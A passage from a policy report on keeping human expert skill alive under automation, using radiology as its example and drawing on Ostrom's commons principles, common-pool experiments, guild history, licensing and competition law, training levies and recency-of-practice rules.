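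Cox and colleagues found exactly that two-to-one ratio for nested enterprises. For accountable monitors, they found 35 supportive cases and three unsupportive ones. If such monitors made no difference, researchers would have to be nearly 12 times as likely to write up a supportive case as an unsupportive one to produce that result. Selection bias could therefore plausibly explain the weakest results in the table, but is an unlikely explanation for the strongest.

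There are some reasons to doubt this support for the principles. Cox and colleagues found part of their material in the library of Ostrom's research centre at Indiana University. An earlier version of their review, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), covered 112 studies and reported that none was negative about the principles on empirical grounds. With so many places and methods, one would expect a few failures by chance alone. But the 31 studies in the 2010 review that never mentioned the principles were at least as favourable as the 60 that did, so the original researchers' loyalty to Ostrom's list does not explain the support.

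In *Ostrom, Hardin and the commons*, the public policy scholar Eduardo Araral criticized the review. Cox, Villamayor-Tomas and Arnold (2016) replied in *Design principles in commons science* that some of his criticisms were factual errors, but they accepted two important points: that it is hard to work out from a set of cases how the variables affect one another, and that their review had treated different outcomes as if they were the same.

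A forest might thrive because a powerful family keeps everyone else out, which would be a poor outcome for the village. Likewise, a profession could preserve its skills by admitting very few people and charging a great deal. Anyone testing commons rules on a profession would therefore have to decide beforehand whether success meant skilled experts, enough experts, or affordable ones.

### Principles in combination

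Ostrom's principles are hard to separate partly because communities tend to adopt several together. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, examined these combinations by recoding 69 of the same cases. They also defined success more strictly, requiring that the resource had not deteriorated and that its users were not in conflict. They counted 11 principles, as in the table above, and found that successful communities met 8.7 on average and unsuccessful ones 4.3.

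| Number of principles met | Irrigation systems that succeeded | Fisheries that succeeded | Forests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| More than 9 | 86% | 100% | 83% |

Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for sets of conditions that successful cases share and unsuccessful ones lack, to find out which combinations of principles mattered. No single principle was enough for success. Rules that fit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions were common in successes and rare in failures, whatever the resource. Graduated sanctions came next, a better result than the table of success rates suggests, perhaps because they help mainly when people already think the rules are fair.

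These results are weaker than they look. Only 27 of the cases had information on all 11 principles, far fewer than the 2,048 ways the principles can combine. In 65% of fisheries cases, the sources had no information on whether monitors were accountable, and in 60% they had none on whether sanctions were graduated. SESMAD's *CBNRM design principles*, an entry in a research database on environmental commons, adds that nobody has produced a single account of how the principles work together to produce success. A profession can reasonably conclude that a single rule, such as a licence condition, is unlikely to be enough, but it cannot tell from these results which six or seven rules would be.

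Baggio and colleagues also suggest that the kind of resource affects which principles matter. Monitoring seems to be more important when the resource stays in place, as a forest does. When the resource moves, as tuna do, people find it hard to watch what others take, and deciding who may take any at all matters more. They offer this distinction only as a starting point. Radiologists can change employers, so they are more like a mobile resource. By this reasoning, a profession should pay particular attention to which employers may draw on its pool of experts, and on what terms.

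### Who pays the forest guard?

Forests provide some of the most direct evidence on monitoring because researchers can compare the condition of the trees with the number of guards. Cox and colleagues describe several such studies. In 1997, Agrawal and Yadama found that forests in India's Kumaon Himalaya were in better condition where villages had hired a guard for more months. But in 2006, Agrawal and Chhatre studied 95 community forests in the Indian Himalaya and found that those with guards were in worse condition.

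Agrawal and Chhatre argued that villagers hired guards because their forests were in poor condition. If so, the guards may have been helping even in forests that looked degraded. Any comparison of professions would have the same problem. A profession whose members suspected their skills were declining might introduce strict tests and inspections, and then look worse than a complacent profession that had introduced none. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to follow each profession from before it introduced its rules.

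Gautam and Shivakoti compared two forests in the Middle Hills of Nepal whose guards had different employers. In Jylachitti forest, every household contributed to the wages of two guards, and the villagers supervised their work. In Dhulikhel forest, the local authorities paid the guards, and the villagers did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people were taking too much from Dhulikhel.

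This fits the strong result for accountable monitors, but the two forests differed in another way. The Dhulikhel municipality had banned all harvesting, even of the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always gathered for animal bedding and firewood. The villagers may have ignored the guards because they resented the rule. A licensing body could provoke the same reaction by requiring practice that radiologists thought pointless, even if its inspectors were good.

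Communities can also have rules that they don't enforce. Ghate and Nagendra studied three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra that all had graduated penalties for breaking forest rules. Only one enforced them strictly, and only that one managed its forest successfully.

### A commons in a laboratory

In the field, a community that monitors well usually has other advantages, such as neighbours who know and trust one another. In the laboratory, however, an experimenter can give randomly chosen groups the same resource and vary only the rules.

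A typical common-pool game gives each player tokens to divide between a safe investment, which pays a fixed return, and a shared pool. The pool pays well at first, but each token that anyone adds lowers the return on all the others. In an invented version, five players can each put up to 20 tokens into the pool. If they put in *X* tokens altogether, each one earns 12 − 0.2*X* more than it would in the safe investment, so the group's extra earnings are

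12*X* − 0.2*X*².

These earnings peak at 180 when *X* is 30, or six tokens each. But a player who expects the other four to put in six each can raise her own extra earnings from 36 to about 65 by putting in 18. If everyone reasons this way, they end up putting in ten tokens each. Nobody can then gain by changing only her own choice, and the group earns 100 instead of 180. The experimenter can measure how much of the lost 80 a new rule recovers.

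In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) used a game of this kind to test Thomas Hobbes's claim that agreements are useless unless an outside power enforces them. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, but nothing bound them to their promises. Other groups could not talk but could pay to fine one another. A third set of groups talked once and could then fine one another in later rounds.

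Letting players talk raised earnings substantially, although the theory behind Hardin's pasture predicts no effect, because a promise does not change what a player gains by breaking it. Fines without talk helped much less, because the cost of fining one another cancelled out the players' gains from restraint. Groups that agreed on a plan and chose to back it with fines did very well and rarely needed to use them.

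### Fines without agreements

Later experiments have confirmed the value of talking more consistently than that of fines. In 2010, Marco Janssen, Ostrom and colleagues published an experiment with a more realistic game, in which players moved around a screen collecting tokens that grew back faster when other tokens remained nearby. Groups harvested much more when they could talk, and the improvement lasted after the experimenters stopped the conversation. Fines on their own did not increase the harvest. Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, suggests that communication alone may be enough for users to manage a commons efficiently without an outside regulator.

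*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports that fines did not increase cooperation or the yield from the resource, whether or not the players could also make informal agreements. Earlier experiments had found that fines increased cooperation, but in games where every contribution was worth the same amount. In this experiment, the value of a contribution depended on how much others had contributed, as the value of one more trained radiologist depends on how many a region already has. The result therefore gives reason to doubt that penalties alone will make hospitals train specialists.

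The cost of punishment explains part of this. In most of these games, a player who spends one unit takes three from the person she fines, so the group loses four. The fine is worthwhile only if the extra cooperation it produces earns the group more than four units. That may happen in a long game, where a few early fines improve behaviour for many rounds, but a short game ends before the players see much of the benefit.

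People also punish the wrong targets. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same game in cities from Boston to Muscat. In some cities, players often fined people who had contributed more than they had themselves, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines or because they disliked being shown up. Fines did little to increase cooperation in those cities. If rival hospitals could penalize one another directly, they might also punish a hospital whose generous training embarrassed them.

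It is less clear whether fines add anything once people can talk. They helped in the 1992 experiment but seemed unnecessary in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*. The results may differ because the 1992 groups that had both fines and discussion talked only once. An agreement that players cannot renew may need enforcement, whereas people who meet regularly can deal with a lapse by discussing it. The order may matter too, since groups in an experiment that allowed both talking and punishment used far fewer sanctions if they talked first.

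The field cases cannot show whether sanctions work without communication, because farmers who share a canal talk to one another all the time. In Valencia, sanctions work among neighbours who helped make the rule, can watch the trial and expect to meet the offender next week. In the laboratory, a fine usually comes from another player, who needs no evidence and hears no defence. The experiments therefore limit Ostrom's fifth principle more than they contradict it. They suggest that sanctions help to maintain an agreement people have already made but are a poor way of creating one. This is consistent with some fieldwork, including Frances Cleaver's study of villages in western Zimbabwe that shared water supplies, which found that people preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus rather than imposing penalties.

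For hospitals, the remedy with the best experimental support is therefore for decision-makers to meet and agree on what each will do. Because of competition law, a professional body or public agency might have to convene the meetings.

### Small first penalties and flat ones

None of these experiments shows that penalties should start small. To test that, an experimenter would have to give some groups a rising scale of fines and others a flat fine, with the same chance of getting caught. Few studies make this comparison. The field data don't settle the question either, because a case without graduated sanctions may have had harsh penalties, weak ones or none at all. The difference between 65% and 25% success in the table above could arise because some enforcement is better than none, even if starting low has no added benefit.

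There is still a good argument for starting with a low penalty if inspectors make mistakes or honest people have lapses. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance each year of finding a breach at an honest firm, and a 40% chance at a firm that deliberately neglects training. With a flat fine of 220, as in the earlier twenty-firm example, about 40% of honest firms would pay at least once in ten years. If the first breach brought only a warning and later ones cost 220, about 9% of honest firms would pay, compared with 95% of deliberate offenders.

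However, a firm that gains 88 a year by automating junior work would keep that gain for two and a half years, on average, before inspectors first caught it, and it would then receive only a warning. A small first penalty therefore suits a profession in which most employers want to comply, but it only delays enforcement if most are waiting to see what they can get away with.

### Would the rules transfer to a national profession?

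Neither kind of evidence comes from anything much like radiology. Cox and colleagues studied community-run resources and say they cannot tell from their data whether the principles work on a larger scale. The laboratory groups usually had fewer than ten members. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003), by Thomas Dietz, Ostrom and Paul Stern, describes the conditions that make a commons easier to govern, which can be used to judge how far the results might apply to radiology.

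One condition is that people can monitor the resource and its use cheaply. Unaided skill is harder to observe than water in a ditch, but a national body should be able to afford to test a sample of each cohort. Checking what every hospital does with its juniors would cost more, although the software could help by recording whether a junior had committed to a reading before seeing the computer's. Most professions do not meet this condition now, but they could come much closer.

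Dietz, Ostrom and Stern also thought governance was easier when the resource, its users and their technology changed at a moderate pace. A profession under rapid automation does worst on this condition. Irrigators can change a rule, see what happens in the next dry season and change it again. If a profession changed its training requirements in 2027 and training took ten years, the first experts trained entirely under the new rules would qualify in 2037. By then, the software might do different work and make different mistakes. It would be safer to require certain skills and test them often than to require a particular tool or number of scans.

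Automation may also weaken the motive for keeping any rules. Several studies that Cox and colleagues cite found that commons are more likely to last when their users depend on them, and that links to outside markets can undermine cooperation. A hospital with good software depends less on radiologists each year, or believes that it does. This problem is more fundamental than the speed of change, because better rules cannot make hospitals care about a resource they think they no longer need.

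Another condition is dense social ties, with frequent face-to-face meetings. A profession with tens of thousands of members cannot be as close-knit as a canal community, but parts of it may come close. Specialists in children's scans may all know one another, and the heads of radiology in ten neighbouring hospitals could meet every month. The experiments on talking are most relevant to groups like these. But the people with the closest ties are mostly practitioners, while executives who have never met may make the decisions about automation. Regional groups could bring both together and send representatives to a national body, which would be a form of nested enterprise. Nesting has the weakest field evidence in the table, so this proposal is reasonable but untested.

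P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons* lists problems that Ostrom saw in moving from local commons to global ones: the difficulty of involving everyone in decisions, cultural differences, faster change, and the lack of an alternative if the resource fails. A national profession also has difficulty involving everyone and faces faster change. It can usually recruit from abroad if it runs short of experts, but that would not help if other countries had relied on the same software and cut their own training.

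The last condition is whether users can easily exclude outsiders. Licensing laws bar unlicensed people from practising, but they do not keep out employers that hire experts and train none. If a profession is compared to a fishery, the experts are the fish and the employers are the boats. To control access by employers that do not train, a professional body would need the power to charge them or to stop them from hiring its members.

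## Historical and economic studies of guilds, professional bodies and training levies

For several centuries, European craft guilds had the power over employers that today's professional bodies lack. A guild was an association of the masters in one trade, who ran the workshops, hired the workers and taught the apprentices. Town or state governments gave guild members the exclusive right to practise the trade locally. The masters therefore organized the work and also set the rules for training, much as Valencia's farmers both used the water and governed the canals.

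Some historians think guilds used this power to preserve skills, and others think they used it mainly to keep competitors out. A modern body strong enough to make hospitals train radiologists could do either.

### How apprenticeship contracts worked

*Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2018) describes a master craftsman as producing both goods and new craftsmen. The apprentice gave his labour in partial exchange for training, and many families also paid a fee in advance. In London, 74% of engravers' apprentices paid a fee, compared with 17% of blacksmiths' apprentices. A boy who couldn't pay might agree to serve longer, as in seventeenth-century Vienna. Terms of three or four years were normal on the Continent. An English statute of 1563 set the term at seven years, but many London apprentices left early.

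The bargain was hard to enforce because each side delivered at a different time. Suppose an apprentice costs his master 10 in each of his first two years and earns him 12 in each of the next two. The master ends up 4 ahead if the apprentice stays all four years, but 8 behind if a rival hires him after three. The master could also cheat, by using the apprentice for errands and teaching him little. The apprentice might not find out until the end of his term, and a court would struggle to establish what he should have learned.

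*Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (Epstein, 1998) describes several safeguards for apprenticeship agreements. Masters demanded entry fees, raised apprentices' wages over the term and promised a payment on completion. De la Croix and colleagues point out that delaying the payment only shifts the temptation to break the agreement to the master, who can dismiss the apprentice before the payment is due. Someone else had to hold both to the agreement. Guilds could penalize or boycott masters who broke the rules, and they found an apprentice a new master if the first one died. They did not try to specify what masters taught, because they could judge only the result.

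### Did guilds share the cost of training?

Adam Smith thought long apprenticeships existed to limit competition, since most crafts took less than seven years to learn. Epstein replied that masters used the later years to recover the cost of training apprentices in the earlier ones. He saw guilds as "cost sharing rather than price-fixing cartels." They made every workshop follow the same training rules so that none could profit by poaching from the rest.

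Epstein's main evidence is that guilds made membership compulsory. He argued that if guilds had chiefly offered cheap credit or help in hard times, craftsmen would have been eager to join. But many stayed out. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild. Compulsory membership makes sense if members paid to train workers whom outsiders could then hire.

But compulsory membership makes just as much sense for a cartel, because craftsmen who stay outside can undercut its members' prices. The timing gives Epstein somewhat better evidence. The earliest references to craft guilds concern apprenticeship contracts, and unfinished apprenticeships became more common in England as the guilds lost influence in the late eighteenth century, though this doesn't show which change caused the other.

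*The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) finds that guilds often failed to provide the training Epstein credits them with. In the mid-eighteenth century, less than half of the new masters in the Paris goldsmiths' guild had entered through a proper apprenticeship. A third were masters' children who had not served one, and a quarter entered through special privileges, which guilds commonly sold. Fewer than a tenth of the ribbon-makers of Rouen had completed a guild apprenticeship. A guild that certified its members' children regardless of skill protected their incomes at the expense of its own training system.

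The same crafts also flourished in places without guilds. Linen weaving, lace making and scythe making had guilds in much of Germany and Italy but none in many parts of England and the Low Countries, where masters and trainees made private contracts. Ogilvie concludes that guilds were neither necessary nor sufficient for people to acquire skills. Whether a craft had a guild depended on whether its practitioners had enough political influence to get one.

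### Whom the guild's boundary kept out

Guilds had very clear boundaries, which is Ostrom's first principle and one of those well supported by the field studies. Most excluded women, Jews, migrants and people born outside marriage, along with anyone who could not afford to join. In the sixteenth century, Parisian grocers charged a journeyman, a worker who had finished his apprenticeship, about nine years' wages to become a master. In 1669, a German court fined a weaver a maidservant's annual wage for letting a female servant weave.

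It is less certain how closed the guilds were in practice. Prak, Crowston and colleagues (2020), in *Access to the Trade*, collected records on more than 100,000 masters in 27 European towns in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They reasoned that a guild with a valuable monopoly would reserve places for members' sons and for locals. Some did, such as the butchers of 's-Hertogenbosch, in the Netherlands, who admitted only their own sons and sons-in-law, including toddlers. But most masters in the sample were either immigrants to the town or locals unrelated to a member.

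These records weaken the claim that guilds were family clubs more than the claim that they were monopolies, since a guild could admit strangers and still limit their number or charge them high fees. The sample also consists of people who got in, so it gives little evidence about those whom the fees deterred. Prak and colleagues acknowledge that almost all guilds excluded women, so their measure of openness applies only to men.

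A profession can admit anyone who acquires the skill, or it can limit how many people may acquire it. Only the first kind of boundary helps to renew a pool of expertise. Ostrom's principle requires a community to know who its members are, but it doesn't specify how many there should be. Limiting numbers helps a fishery, where fewer boats leave more fish, but it depletes a profession's expertise because fewer people are trained.

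The guilds also show a limit of relying on members to monitor each other. They inspected cloth, but according to Ogilvie their penalties for poor quality were usually too mild to deter it. One German inspector complained in 1660 that anyone who criticized the inspections made enemies. Small fines seem to have been enough in Castellón, but there a farmer who took water out of turn harmed another farmer, whereas a weaver who sold bad cloth harmed a customer, who had no say in the guild. Patients are in a similar position to those customers if radiologists alone judge whether radiologists can still catch errors.

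### What guilds did about machines

Guilds also faced a form of automation. A fourteenth-century Catalan writer imagined a shoemaker whose new tools let him make 70 shoes a day where others made 20, and predicted that this would ruin 100 or 200 shoemakers. Epstein argued that guilds generally welcomed techniques that made skill more valuable and resisted machines that replaced it, because those machines reduced the value of the training their members had already paid for.

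Guild members disagreed about new technology. In seventeenth-century London, wholesalers and the richer master weavers introduced ribbon looms up to eight times as productive as the old ones, despite fierce opposition from small masters and journeymen. Opponents were more successful on much of the Continent, and Ogilvie reports that most European governments blocked imports of the cheap ribbons these looms produced. She finds that guilds slowed innovation overall, and notes that the machinery of the Industrial Revolution appeared in English towns without guilds, such as Manchester and Birmingham.

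None of those ribbon-makers claimed that customers needed hand weavers to catch the looms' mistakes. A profession that wants to preserve unaided skill for oversight can make that argument, and it may be right. It would still have to show that the skill catches errors, because practitioners have the same financial reason to defend their skill whether it is useful or obsolete.

### Learning from more than one master

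De la Croix and colleagues ask a different question about guilds, namely how well each system spreads knowledge. In their model, masters differ in how cheaply they can produce, and an apprentice cannot tell who is good until he has worked for them. He learns the technique of every master he works with and keeps the best one. If *k* is the stock of knowledge, *m* the number of randomly chosen masters each apprentice learns from, and ν the contribution of new ideas, then

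next generation's *k* = (*m* + ν)*k*.

With ν at 0.1, knowledge (*k*) grows by 10% a generation if everyone learns from one master, and more than doubles if everyone learns from two. Output grows more slowly than *k*, but the ranking is the same. But a second teacher helps only if he knows something different. In a clan, a boy learns from relatives, and his uncle probably trained under the same people as his father. Guilds let apprentices learn from strangers, and journeymen carried techniques from town to town. De la Croix and colleagues think this helps to explain why Western Europe pulled ahead of regions where families controlled training.

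In the model, the effort of teaching rises with the square of the number of apprentices. If every apprentice in a stable population has two masters, every master has two apprentices, which takes four times the effort of teaching one. Similarly, a region that rotated junior radiologists through several hospitals would spread good methods faster, but only if it set aside enough of senior radiologists' time for teaching.

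The model assumes that nobody knows anything about a master's ability in advance, which the paper acknowledges is implausible if taken literally. Its assessment of guilds depends on what they are compared with. Guilds did better than clans where the state was too weak to enforce contracts, but where courts could enforce them, the guilds' restrictions on competition became the more important effect. This fits the rapid progress of Britain and the Netherlands after 1600, though other things could explain that too.

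A modern hospital can use the courts rather than a guild to hold a trainee to a contract, but courts do not make anyone offer the contract. Masters took apprentices willingly because a boy's labour was worth having, and automation may remove that incentive.

### Medicine, from a register to a licence

Medicine shows how an occupation can distinguish its qualified members without a guild-style monopoly on practice. Britain's Medical Act of 1858 created a single national register of qualified doctors so that patients could tell them from unqualified practitioners. It also created a council, now the General Medical Council, to keep the register and oversee medical education. Unregistered healers could still treat people, but they could not claim to be registered or sue for medical fees, and they were barred from many public posts.

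A register gives the public information and leaves the choice to them, whereas a licensing law makes it illegal to practise without a licence. American states adopted medical licensing in the late nineteenth century and later tightened it by requiring training at approved schools. After Abraham Flexner's critical report on medical education in 1910, many weak schools closed, as did five of the seven schools that trained Black doctors. Because the reforms raised standards and narrowed access at the same time, it is hard to say how much of the loss of access was necessary to raise standards.

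Neither system obliges a hospital to train anyone, and the funding for training is decided separately from the boundary. Hospitals train medical specialists largely because somebody else pays. In the United States, the federal Medicare programme pays hospitals to train junior doctors, and in 1997 Congress capped the number of posts it would support at most hospitals.

Some of the best evidence that licensing can protect the public comes from midwifery. American states and cities began to regulate midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used these differences to estimate that requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. This was a first requirement in a dangerous occupation where many practitioners had no formal training, so the finding does not show that a stricter licence would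 have saved more lives.

Studies of other occupations are less favourable. The White House's 2015 review, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, found that stricter licensing went with higher prices in nine of 11 studies and with better quality in only two of 12. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), estimate that licensing reduces the total value that workers and consumers get from an occupation by about 12%. Their figure applies to occupations that some states license and others don't, so it is of little use for judging the licensing of doctors, whom every state licenses, but more useful for predicting what might happen if states began to license software engineers or financial analysts.

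### The cartel objection

Together, the history and the licensing studies support a serious objection to letting a profession govern its own expertise. Members of a professional body earn more when there are fewer of them or when the rules require more of their work. They also know more about the work than outsiders do, so legislators find it hard to tell whether a standard is necessary or just profitable for members. Members also have much stronger reasons to lobby than the people who pay for their services.

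Ogilvie argues that guilds survived because their costs were large in total but spread thinly, while their benefits went to small groups that could organize easily. One German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings on lobbying and outside disputes every year for more than 150 years. A rule meant to preserve radiologists' skills could create the same imbalance. Suppose a region of two million people has 200 radiologists, and each needs to read 200 scans a year without software to stay competent, but their professional body sets the minimum at 500. At $20 a scan, the 60,000 extra readings would bring in $6,000 a year for each radiologist and cost each resident 60 cents. The radiologists would defend the rule and face little opposition.

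Epstein's defenders can reply that guilds were often too weak to enforce a monopoly. In the seventeenth century, for example, inspectors from London's coopers' guild visited no more than 30 workshops every three months. This reply does little to support professional bodies, because a body too weak to restrict competition would also be too weak to enforce training. Ogilvie adds that imperfect enforcement still did damage by pushing outsiders into a riskier illegal trade.

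The evidence on midwives supports a better reply, which is that restricting entry can do more good than harm if untrained people cause serious harm and customers can't identify them beforehand. Catching errors in automated work may well meet both conditions in radiology, but probably doesn't in most office work. Requiring employers to train entrants also differs from limiting their number, because it increases the supply of experts, whereas a cartel tries to restrict it. Experienced members might resist a duty to train for that reason. Minimum practice requirements are much easier to abuse, so an independent body should set them from test results.

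### When practitioners make the rules

The cartel objection carries weight in American competition law. The leading case, *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, began when non-dentists started whitening teeth at low prices. The state's dental board, six of whose eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists, sent dozens of letters ordering the whiteners to stop. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, then brought a case against the board in the commission's own tribunal.

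The board argued that it was immune as a state agency, but in 2015 the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. A board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state has a clear policy of displacing competition and actively supervises the board. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not be a participant in the market. An unsupervised board can still adopt a rule, but it must be ready to defend it under competition law like any private association.

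Under this decision, a radiology board that required every hospital to read some scans without software would face less legal risk if public officials reviewed and approved the rule. Requiring that review resembles Ostrom's seventh principle because the state recognizes the profession's right to organize, though here it keeps a veto. The review also gives patients representation, which the guilds did not.

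In the United States, hospitals that agreed among themselves to limit automation would face a serious legal risk. An agreement among competitors to avoid a cheaper method restricts competition, and good motives may not make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code barred members from competing on price for engineering work. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The court held that an association may not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because that is for Congress to decide. Hospitals would be making nearly the same argument if they said competition was driving them to automate too much.

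An agreement to train people together would be easier to defend, particularly if each hospital remained free to automate as it liked. Even so, a group of doctors sued in 2002 over the common matching system that American hospitals use to allocate junior doctors to training posts, claiming that it held down their pay. Congress passed a law in 2004 to protect the system. European Union law is somewhat more flexible, and can exempt an agreement among competitors if the agreement improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it must and leaves real competition in place. To qualify, hospitals that agreed to forgo some automation would need evidence that it was degrading oversight and that no milder rule would be enough.

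Legislation avoids most of these difficulties, and employers may lawfully campaign for it together. They can also use collective bargaining, because United States competition law largely exempts genuine agreements between unions and employers about working conditions. Meetings like those that worked well in laboratory experiments are therefore possible, but their legal risk depends on who convenes them and what they decide.

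### German chambers

Germany has kept some of the guilds' institutions but removed most of their power to exclude. The law requires businesses to join a local chamber of commerce or skilled crafts and pay dues to it. The chambers check that workplaces and trainers are suitable, register apprenticeship contracts and organize final examinations, in which representatives of employers, workers and vocational schools take part. Apprentices typically split their week between a firm and a public school for about three years.

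The chambers make it less tempting to poach a half-trained apprentice, though they don't forbid it, because he must finish his term and pass the examination to get a qualification that employers across the country recognize. After that he can leave, and the certificate helps a rival see what he is worth. Firms with no apprentices help pay for the system's administration through compulsory dues, but the firm that trains still bears the cost of wages and supervision.

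In Germany, apprentices' work offsets most of the cost of training them. In a survey for the 2017/18 training year, the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training found that an average apprentice cost the firm about €20,900 a year and did work worth about €14,400, leaving a net cost of about €6,500. Firms that kept the apprentice afterwards also saved on recruitment. Even so, only around a fifth of German firms train apprentices. If AI took over half of the apprentices' productive work and nothing else changed, the net cost would rise to about €13,700. The German system therefore also depends on the value of junior work, which a chamber's inspections and examinations cannot replace.

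Construction goes further, perhaps because builders change employers often. German construction firms, including those that train nobody, pay a share of their wage bill into an industry fund. The fund reimburses training firms for much of an apprentice's pay, most of it in the first year, when the apprentice is least productive. This closely matches Ostrom's second principle and the practice of the Philippine irrigators who received water in proportion to the work they put in.

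### What happened to Britain's levy

A training levy taxes employers and gives the money back to those that train their workers. Britain introduced its apprenticeship levy in April 2017. Employers with a wage bill above £3 million a year pay 0.5% of the amount over that threshold. In England, the money goes into an account that the employer can spend on approved apprenticeship training and assessment, but not on apprentices' wages. For most of the levy's existence, employers lost any money they had not used within two years.

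The Department for Education's figures show a large change in who received training.

| Apprenticeships started in England | 2016/17 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 495,000 | 337,000 |
| People under 19 | 123,000 | 78,000 |
| Intermediate level, the lowest | 261,000 | 76,000 |
| Higher level, including degrees | 37,000 | 113,000 |

The total fell by about a third, and the number at the lowest level by about 70%, while higher-level apprenticeships tripled. The levy was not the only cause. The government changed the rules on content and off-the-job training around the same time, which got rid of some poor courses, and the pandemic also fell within this period. But the levy's incentives favoured the shift, because an employer with money to use up could spend it on management or accountancy qualifications for existing staff, and many did. The National Audit Office reported in 2019 that some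 levy-paying employers were using apprenticeships in place of professional development they would have offered anyway. The government eventually responded to the spending on older staff by restricting funding for new master's-level apprenticeships, from January 2026, largely to people under 22.

A levy can make every large employer contribute and still fail to renew the pool of skilled workers. Britain's levy gave each employer first claim on the money it had paid in, so it did less than the German construction fund does to move money from firms that poach workers to firms that train them. It also paid for enrolment in courses, although the shortage was of places for beginners.

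A levy to protect oversight capacity would also reward automation if it measured each employer's benefit by the number of experts it employs. Suppose ten hospitals share the $2 million annual cost of training radiologists in this way. A hospital with 20 of the region's 200 radiologists pays 10%, or $200,000. If it then buys software, reads as many scans as before and cuts its radiologists to ten while the other hospitals change nothing, it employs ten of the remaining 190 and its bill falls to about $105,000. If the hospitals instead paid according to the number of scans they produced, by any method, its bill would not have fallen. The money could then go to whichever hospitals gave juniors supervised practice without the software.

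## Studies of recency-of-practice rules in licensing

A levy can pay to train new radiologists, but it doesn't keep qualified ones in practice. Regulators in several fields address this with recency-of-practice rules, under which people who have worked too little recently usually have to meet extra requirements before they return. These rules already provide a way to require experts to maintain the pool of experts they belong to. It is less clear whether they preserve skill, or whether they would still do so if software did the difficult part of the work.

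### What the rules require

*Conditions of licenses*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets one of the more demanding rules. It requires nuclear power-reactor operators to actively do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short keeps the licence but must work 40 hours under another operator's direction and tour the whole plant before returning to the controls. *Pilot qualification*, in the same code, requires American airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings within the preceding 90 days, in the type of aircraft they fly or an approved simulator.

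Health regulators tend to count hours over several years. The Nursing and Midwifery Council requires British nurses to practise for 450 hours in three years. Australian nurses have five years to complete the same number under a 2016 standard, which the Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Recency of practice* page still listed as current in May 2026. The Australian standard may soon change. Ahpra, which regulates Australia's health professions with their national boards, proposed a common minimum for 14 boards in its *Public consultation review of recency of practice and CPD registration standards* (2026). Practitioners would need 450 hours in three years or 150 hours in the last 12 months.

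| Practitioners | Minimum recent practice | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| US power-reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | 40 hours of supervised shift work |
| US airline pilots | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Three more under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure |
| UK nurses and midwives | 450 hours in three years | A return-to-practice programme or a Test of Competence |
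| Australian nurses and midwives | 450 hours in five years | An approved programme or supervised practice |
| Most other Australian health professions | 450 hours in three years, often with the option of 150 hours in 12 months | Whatever the board decides in the individual case |

The reactor rule works out to at least 224 hours of practice a year, the British nursing rule to 150 and the Australian one to 90, which is less than two and a half weeks of full-time work. The length of the counting period matters more than the total. A British nurse could work full time for 12 weeks, stay away for more than two and a half years and still have enough hours to renew. A reactor operator who worked only the first week of one quarter and the last week of the next would be away for less than six months.

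The American rules also place some of the duty on employers. An airline may not use a pilot who lacks the three landings, and a representative of the nuclear plant must certify that a lapsed operator has completed his supervised hours. An employer that gives its staff too little practice will therefore soon be unable to use them. But the nursing rules apply to the individual nurse, who may have little control over her work. The Australian Nursing and Midwifery Federation, a union, raised a similar complaint about compulsory training in its *Draft Revised Recency of Practice and Continuing Professional Development Registration Standards* (2026). It wants a formal standard or guidance that requires employers to give staff protected time for this training. Radiologists would need similar protection if their licence required unaided practice.

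### Recent practice and pilots' skills

Much of the best evidence that recent practice matters comes from airline pilots, because a flight simulator can record exactly how far a pilot strays from the correct path. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Gan and Gan report that recent flight practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also found that airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to recent flying experience.

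Neither study assigned pilots to different amounts of practice. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand may do more of it and also be better at it. Long-haul pilots make fewer landings than short-haul pilots, but they may also differ in age and career. Choosing the 126 pilots at random made them more representative of their colleagues but did not remove these differences. A trial could settle whether practice improves skill by asking a randomly chosen half of a group to fly by hand more often for six months, then testing everyone.

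For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, though many said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while supervising the automation tended to retain these mental skills better.

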